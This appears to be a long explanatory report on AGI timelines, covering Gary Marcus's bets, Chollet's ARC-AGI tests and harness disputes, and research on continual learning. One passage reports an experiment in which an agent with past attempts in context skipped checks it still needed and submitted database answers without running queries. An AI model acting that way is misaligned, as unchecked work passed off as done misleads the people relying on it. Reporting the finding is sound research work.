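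By the standard Marcus set in 2022, that is a fair point in his favour. The reply is that the intelligence still comes from the scaled network. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues let a language model practise inserting calls to a calculator and other tools, and kept the calls that helped it predict the following text. The model learned from its own data when to use a tool. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write and run code, and writing a correct program already requires rules, variables and nested structure. Infobae distinguishes modern agents from the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. In a modern agent, the model supplies the knowledge, and the software only manages permissions, tools and memory. The share of code lines is therefore a poor measure of who was right.

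For forecasting, the dispute over credit matters mainly for what it implies about when AGI will arrive. If an LLM with a code interpreter is the hybrid Marcus wanted, the field found it within about two years of his wager with Alexander, mostly through engineering, and the lack of it can no longer delay AGI. If it is not the hybrid he wanted, he can't cite it as vindication. To be consistent, he would have to argue that tools were one of several missing pieces, and that AI still lacks lasting cognitive models and reliable reasoning in domains where answers can't be checked. Marcus also says that rivals now agree with him. His article *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects another new architecture.

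Mathematics has become the hardest case for both sides. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used that proof as their example of a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and found every step valid. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

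In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of human-written formal mathematics. He compared the result with Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which didn't generalise to much else. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he had written that OpenAI's large October release of mathematical results might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that nobody could tell which without knowing the failure rate.

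The same doubt applies to the Riemann proof, since a finished proof contains only the steps that passed Lean's check. Still, Lean doesn't come up with arguments, so the ideas came from Claude and Alpöge. The result counts against any claim that networks cannot contribute to long chains of exact reasoning. Marcus's narrower claim, that networks need a symbolic checker to be trusted, may still be true, and most work outside mathematics and programming has no such checker.

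### The dates and the bets

Most of Marcus's dated claims answer predictions by Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000. Marcus would win unless AI could do at least three of these in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations
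- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries
- convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

In 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recounted in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other backers raised the stake to $500,000 within days. Musk never replied, so there is no bet. In the same letter, Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship cars in 2022 or 2023 that could drive themselves anywhere, and he was right.

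Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered a $1 million bet on this too and that Musk responded to neither offer. Marcus counts the 2025 prediction as a failure, which is reasonable because even the Riemann proof a year later needed an expert's guidance.

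Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet on these terms, Brundage would expect to profit only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the money matters less than the odds suggest.

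Four of the tasks come from the Musk offer, whose cooking task was dropped. The others are learning almost any new video game within hours, writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing brief biographies and obituaries without hallucinations, plus three to be done with little or no human involvement: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries. A panel agreed by both men will judge what is feasible at a modest cost per task, around $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort. Ten entirely separate systems would not count. The proof task requires correctly converting all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

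Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. If he gets only one of them, he needs all seven other tasks. The discovery looks the most attainable. Alpöge's months of guidance probably disqualify the Riemann proof, but Quanta reported that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The judges would have to decide whether any of those results shifts a paradigm. Good writing seems further off, since Zvi judged in late November that AIs remain "remarkably bad at it".

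Converting proofs is also less settled than recent headlines imply. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and found that the accompanying Lean code doesn't match the written proof. The code probably proves the result by another route, but the bet requires a faithful translation of the written proof.

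In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That was before the autumn's mathematical results, and it seems too harsh for the novel and film tasks unless "reliably" means almost never making a mistake. Forecasters on Metaculus had been far more optimistic about AI's prospects on some tasks. A January 2025 copy of the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, and a 99% chance for the novel task. Forecasters thus expected Marcus to beat Brundage in 2027, but they also expected AI to manage most of the achievements he had proposed to Musk by the end of 2029.

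With a little over a year to run, Marcus is still the favourite against Brundage, mainly because the bet requires so many things at once. A win would be weak evidence that AI needs symbolic reasoning, since a network could fail to write a great screenplay for many other reasons. Marcus has bet only that AGI will not arrive by 2025, 2027 or 2029, not on when it will. He came closest to estimating how long it will take in his 2022 letter to Musk, where he doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the missing tools, take them from the laboratory into production and integrate them.

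## Why does Chollet think AI must learn new skills more efficiently, and what have the ARC tests shown?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks AI systems need far too much practice to learn a skill. Scaling gives them more practice, which he thinks hides how badly they handle unfamiliar tasks. To test this argument, he created ARC, a public set of visual puzzles that people find easy. He has since helped to replace it twice, each time with a harder version. AI systems now score above 90% on all three versions, but on the newest they do so under only one of two sets of test conditions.

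### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence unless we know how the system got it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with other things. A chess program may instead owe its skill to rules its programmers wrote, or to millions of practice games. Chollet uses "priors" for the knowledge a system starts with and "experience" for the useful information it receives while learning. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, even if it can't handle anything new.

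He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains for the priors and experience it has, with extra credit for tasks that require it to go beyond its training. For a single task, the measure simplifies to

I = θ × GD / (P + E)

Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let H(S) be its length in bits. The symbols then mean:

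- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- P, for priors, is the fraction of S that the untrained system already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that training supplies and the system does not yet have, divided by H(S).
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of S still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets the training examples right.

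The full formula also weights each task by its importance, allows for different courses of training, and averages over all the tasks.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and GD is 0.5. Two systems each start with 100 relevant bits, so P is 0.1 for both. One reaches the required skill after 400 bits of experience (E = 0.4) and scores θ × 0.5/0.5, or θ. The other learns less from the same experience and needs 900 bits (E = 0.9), so it scores half as much, although both end up equally skilled. If programmers had written the whole solution into a system, its GD and its score would both be zero.

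Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is trained on two points, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if x is above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

Nobody can use the formula to grade a real system, because no algorithm can calculate H in general. It also leaves out compute, so a system that uses a huge amount of compute on each answer scores as well as one that uses little. Chollet suggests measuring efficiency in compute, time, energy and risk as well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sceptical dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation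 of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on, and doesn't claim that his is the only correct one.

### A puzzle and a way to solve it

That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker gets a new input and must draw the output exactly, with three attempts in the original version. The puzzles use no words or familiar pictures. They assume only knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and that small quantities can be counted.

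In one of Chollet's examples, each input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape. In the output, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Most people would see the rule quickly and apply it to a new grid.

A computer can look for the same rule by program search. Chollet proposed starting with a small programming language whose operations reflect those basic ideas, such as finding the red shape, finding the direction from one shape to another, or moving a shape until it touches something. The computer combines operations into candidate programs, runs each on the example inputs, and keeps those that produce the right outputs. In this puzzle, one of the programs it keeps would be "move the red shape towards the blue shape until they touch".

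The search is hard because there are so many possible programs. With 100 possible operations and a program five operations long, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. A neural network trained on the solutions to earlier puzzles can narrow the search by ranking the operations most likely to help with the grids at hand. In this puzzle, it might rank movement above counting or recolouring. If the right operation is always among its top three, the search has to try only 3⁵, or 243, programs. The ranking works something like intuition, and running the programs shows which guesses fit.

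Several programs may fit the examples. If the blue shape was on the right in every example, "move right until they touch" also fits, but it fails when the new grid has the blue shape at the top. Chollet therefore did not expect the simplest program to be reliably correct, and proposed using the three most promising programs for the three attempts.

He left Google in November 2024 and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software firm Zapier. The company aims to reach AGI through program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the field is moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems much as human programmers do.

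### What the scores show

A brute-force search over programs built from hand-written operations won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. LLMs grew enormously over the next few years but made little progress on the puzzles. In 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. In the announcement, they called the belief that scale is all you need "inaccurate".

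The contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the examples in each puzzle before answering. But nobody won the grand prize, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) took this as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

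ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%.

| Test (launch) | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (November 2019) | Contest winner, program search | 2020 | about 20% |
| | o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7% and 87.5% |
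| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| | Contest winner, NVARC | late 2025 | 24% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
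| | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The contest entries ran on limited hardware and were scored on a private set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, scored the commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set. These puzzles are not given to developers, but they pass through the companies' servers during testing, so there is a small risk of a leak.

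Costs fell as scores rose. The cheaper of the two o3 runs cost about $200 a puzzle by later estimates. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported a cost of $2.20 a puzzle for Opus 4.5. It reported $30 a puzzle for a system that scored 54%, which the start-up Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded 90% on both tests, at a cost that Alberto called negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

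ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the objective, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. The score depends on how many moves the player makes, not how much it thinks. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

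The best AI score at ARC-AGI-3's launch was first reported as 0.37%. That score was measured against the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), used a median player as the baseline instead, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50% and put it in the lead.

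Humans solve 100% of the games only in the sense that somebody can solve each one. The foundation included a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and a typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation wanted a plain one because a more elaborate harness can include its designers' own problem-solving. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed by hand. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

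OpenAI objected that the plain harness also handicapped its models. After every move, it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software designed for the test.

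The foundation now reports both kinds of result. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for preserving reasoning and summarising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives total costs of $26,098 for the 62.7% run and $18,817 for the 99.9% run, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

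Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, which it achieved with reasoning at full effort. Most of the gap between the headline scores therefore seems to come from how well the model keeps track of a long game, since it could clearly work out the rules. The lower score still matters because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the new test would require, and ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

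Models' scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still very fast.

### Was an idea missing?

Chollet was right that more pre-training would not by itself produce good scores on ARC. LLMs that answer without reasoning first did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years while their training runs grew, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still did badly in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) likewise concluded from the 2024 contest that progress required more than scaling the old approach. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason before answering, which the foundation calls "the key innovation", though it may not count as a breakthrough.

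But Chollet had thought more was missing than this. In an August 2024 keynote, which the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises, he argued that LLMs could not scale to AGI and that apparent progress on their weaknesses came from brittle fixes. Four months later, an LLM with added reasoning beat every program search result on his test. The top commercial scores have come from LLMs since then.

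Chollet could argue that these systems have adopted a version of his idea. In December 2024 he suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, much as a program search tries candidate programs. Astra's play gives this some support, because it wrote compact notes in its own notation on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and extended it to deal with guards. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to a small LLM that plays by writing and running Python. Nobody had to build a separate program-search engine around a hand-designed language for any of this, so if program search was the missing idea, training and general-purpose coding tools supplied much of it.

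Targeted training could also explain some of the gains. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that this, or something with the same effect, happened with the first two tests. Its evidence is a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model's training included ARC data, which is unsurprising for puzzles published in 2019, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice.

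Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network of only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The same approach scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised training can evidently produce a high score on the first test without general intelligence or even any knowledge of English.

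The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, so practice should help less on them, but it may still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but they don't prove it.

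ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes during the game, which is experience, but not what the model learned beforehand. In Chollet's formula, training on thousands of similar games raises P (prior knowledge) and lowers GD (generalization difficulty), so the same performance would show less intelligence. Training on unrelated text has almost no effect, because P includes only knowledge relevant to the task. We would need to know what OpenAI trained Astra on to tell whether it learned the games efficiently or already had the relevant skills.

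ARC Prize takes a favourable view of Astra but doesn't call it AGI. It had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. But in the adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization", but stresses that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI improving itself.

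Its April paper describes more specifically what is still missing. Reasoning models do well where they already know enough about a subject and a program can check their answers, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. Astra's result weakens that contrast because the games require almost no knowledge, although they do have a clear way to win. LLMs can now work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, at least in puzzles like these. The claim that they learn less efficiently than people in open-ended work has not been refuted, but none of the ARC tests has measured this.

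### How Chollet's dates have moved

In a 2024 podcast, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this as a criticism of the industry's excessive focus on LLMs. He argued that LLMs drew money and researchers away from other ideas, and that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their work.

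At that time he thought AGI was perhaps ten years away. In 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, he shortened this to about five years, or roughly 2030. ARC Prize (2025) had described late 2024 as the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". Chollet had long treated LLMs as fixed stores of patterns, so a model that could adapt to a new puzzle removed one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait. In another interview, as summarised by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he also expected significant developments around 2030.

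Chollet's five-year estimate depends on program synthesis supplying much of what is still missing. It is therefore closer to a project plan than to a forecast of when someone will discover an unknown idea, and he founded a company that is carrying out that plan. Someone who accepts his criticisms of LLMs but doubts program synthesis has no reason to adopt his estimate.

Each test has also lasted less time than the one before. It took five years for any system to do well on ARC-AGI-1, and about 16 months for one to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after its launch. These intervals aren't a clean measure of progress, because developers began to target the tests once they became famous. Still, o3 appeared just after *ARC Prize 2024* had cited the unclaimed prize as a sign that no solution existed. OpenAI, which Chollet had accused of delaying AGI,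 produced both o3's result and Astra's.

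## Is learning after deployment the missing idea?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but once the game is over it keeps nothing it learned unless someone saves its notes. A person would still know the rules next week. Some researchers think the most important thing missing from current methods is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended without losing old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who has written a paper with a language model and has to show it that paper again before they can start on the follow-up.

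### Why the weights stay frozen

A developer could keep adjusting a model's weights while people use it. But updates take compute, the same weights usually serve many customers, and the developer would have to repeat any safety tests on each altered version. There is also a technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, which Davidson (2020), in *Sequential Mastery of Multiple Visual Tasks*, describes as a new task interfering with tasks the network has already learned.

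A network with only two weights shows how this happens. Suppose its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and it has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Both weights are 1. Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Training on B changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and raises it to 3. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would do both jobs, but training on B alone will never find them. It would have to keep seeing examples of A.

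Developers therefore retrain models on a mix of old and new data, which is slow and expensive. Between releases, a model's only new information is the text in its input.

Whatever is in the context window affects the model's answers immediately, with no training. Filling the window costs money, however. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, point out that a transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and that for a long text these can take up more memory than the weights themselves. When the window is full, the model starts again with a summary. (The two work for Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.)

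An agent can also write notes to itself in a file. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent revises a written description of a skill after each task and retrieves it for later ones. It is hard to tell when a note applies, and a rule learned from one kind of bug can end up in the agent's instructions for another. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the same fault in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that treated any note at the start of its context as important, even when it was irrelevant to the question. Newer models handle notes better, and the post predicts that memory files and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

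### The employee who never improves

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that such substitutes fall well short of learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to help produce the show, and rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks such as tidying a transcript. He thought a human editor might start no better, but would notice small things and improve over months. When he corrected an LLM paragraph by paragraph, it began making good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost everything it had picked up when the session ended.

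Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student, a method by which nobody would learn to play. He expects summaries to work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text, but even there he has seen Claude Code undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

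Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years (Dwarkesh Podcast). He expects actual AGI "in the next decade or two" (*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). He also notes that companies pay suppliers to build environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets, though people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. He argues that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they aren't.

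Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem goes deeper than memory. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better learning algorithm.

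Sutskever thinks the usual idea of AGI is mistaken, because people don't start out knowing how to do every job. His target is more like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, and expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He says he has opinions about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge how close he is. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

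Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system cannot get far beyond what people know by imitating them. They propose that agents learn instead from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured results rather than a human rater's opinion of an action. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Sutton has also argued that an agent able to learn continually would need no separate training phase. The essay sets no date for human-level AI, but it presents today's technology as a sufficient foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. Silver and Sutton are therefore more optimistic about timing than Sutskever, although they reject more of the current approach.

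Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expects AGI at about the same time as Patel. His October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast was titled "AGI is still a decade away", which would mean about 2035. He named the lack of continual learning as one of several shortcomings, all of which he considered tractable but difficult. Demis Hassabis also lists continual learning among the missing pieces.

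### Can a model learn how to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that LLMs can't pick up the process of learning from their training text, even though it includes a great deal written by people who were in the middle of learning something.

Byrnes's example uses a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer watches the program improve over a million steps of training and learns to predict its next move. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may imitate the program well at any level of skill it has watched. To imitate the program's further improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights without changing its own, using only its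 activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could eventually find the Q network's learning rule by considering every possible program, but a transformer can consider only what its own layers can compute. In practice, Byrnes says, finding out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps requires running it for that many steps.

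Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. In his view, an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a field that is absent from the training data. He uses "real" continual learning to mean acquiring new ways of thinking, which later learning can build on. He writes that no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert overnight, and that no context window can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

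One commenter on Astral Codex Ten summarised the article as claiming that reinforcement learning cannot turn an imitation learner into a continual learner, and that developers must train for continual learning from the start. Another called its point narrow, because companies now train LLMs in other ways too, and suspected that the remaining obstacle was economic. The article is closer to the narrow reading. Byrnes says that it does not show that LLMs are dumb or unable to scale to superintelligence, and he leaves open whether somebody could build a continual learner around an LLM by updating its weights. In the discussion below the article he goes further, stating as a separate belief that a closed group of LLMs could never invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights.

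The best objection in that discussion concerns chains of thought. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, which limits how many sequential steps it can take each time it produces a token. But it can write down a conclusion, which its first layers can then read and build on. A commenter argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Byrnes replied that such notes are like more pages of the textbook, and that a model that can't understand eigenvectors from the textbook in one pass through its layers won't understand its own notes about them either, because the weights it reads with haven't changed. Another commenter thought Byrnes had misidentified the cause, since transformers have this limit on sequential steps however developers train them.

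Neither side has direct evidence. Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, and that LLMs are most likely to fail in unusual private codebases. Both facts fit his view, but they also fit the simpler view that learning from context works but is still inefficient.

### Putting experience into the weights

Researchers have proposed many ways to let a deployed model change its weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) treats a model as several learning processes, one inside another, running at different speeds. In a standard transformer, the context changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. The paper's module, HOPE, includes a "continuum memory system" that adds speeds in between. It divides some of the weights into groups and updates each group at a different interval, for example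 every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The fast group adapts to the current conversation, while the slow group changes only in response to patterns that persist. When the fast group overwrites something, a slower group may still hold it. The paper reports promising results in language modelling, continual learning and long-context reasoning, but it is not yet known whether the design would still help in a model the size of Claude or GPT-6.

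*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model in two roles and needs no new architecture. The teacher sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, and the student sees only the task. The student attempts the task, and training moves its predictions towards those the teacher would have made at each point in that attempt. The model learns to do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with the demonstration in its context. Because the student trains on text it wrote itself, its behaviour should shift less than if it copied the expert's text directly.

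In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested how much weight updates add to an agent that already keeps its experience in context. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, four streams of related tasks: 22 bugs in one code library, 21 file-management jobs, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to one database. The model attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before letting it learn from them, so every score measures what it had carried over from earlier tasks.

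To learn in context, the agent kept records of its earlier attempts. To learn in its weights, it used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes each success more likely with a strength of 0.75 and each failure less likely with a strength of 0.25. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The table gives success rates averaged over five task orders, using the best-scoring method of choosing which attempts to keep in context.

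| What the agent could change | Code library | File jobs | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding weight updates gained only about two points, not much larger than the statistical error, although it also helped with the three other ways of choosing which attempts to keep. A self-distillation method related to the one above averaged 27.1% when used alone, which was worse than no learning.

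The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With past attempts in its context, the agent stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also began to skip checks it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking.

These results count against the claim that an agent must change its weights to learn anything useful on the job, but they don't show that context could replace years of experience. The streams were short and the model was small. The code library is also public, so the model may have known much about it from pre-training.

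### Is it only a matter of context and cost?

People at the leading laboratories have been less worried about the problem than Patel. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was evidence continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei has also suggested making the context window longer, and Byrnes reads him as thinking it at least possible that this alone would be enough for what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

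Some recent evidence supports them. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored corrections and reports of success or failure in an external memory. With the Mistral Large model, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, are less encouraging. They built sequences of tasks in six fields and compared each system with a copy of itself that forgot everything after each task. Their measure is

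gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

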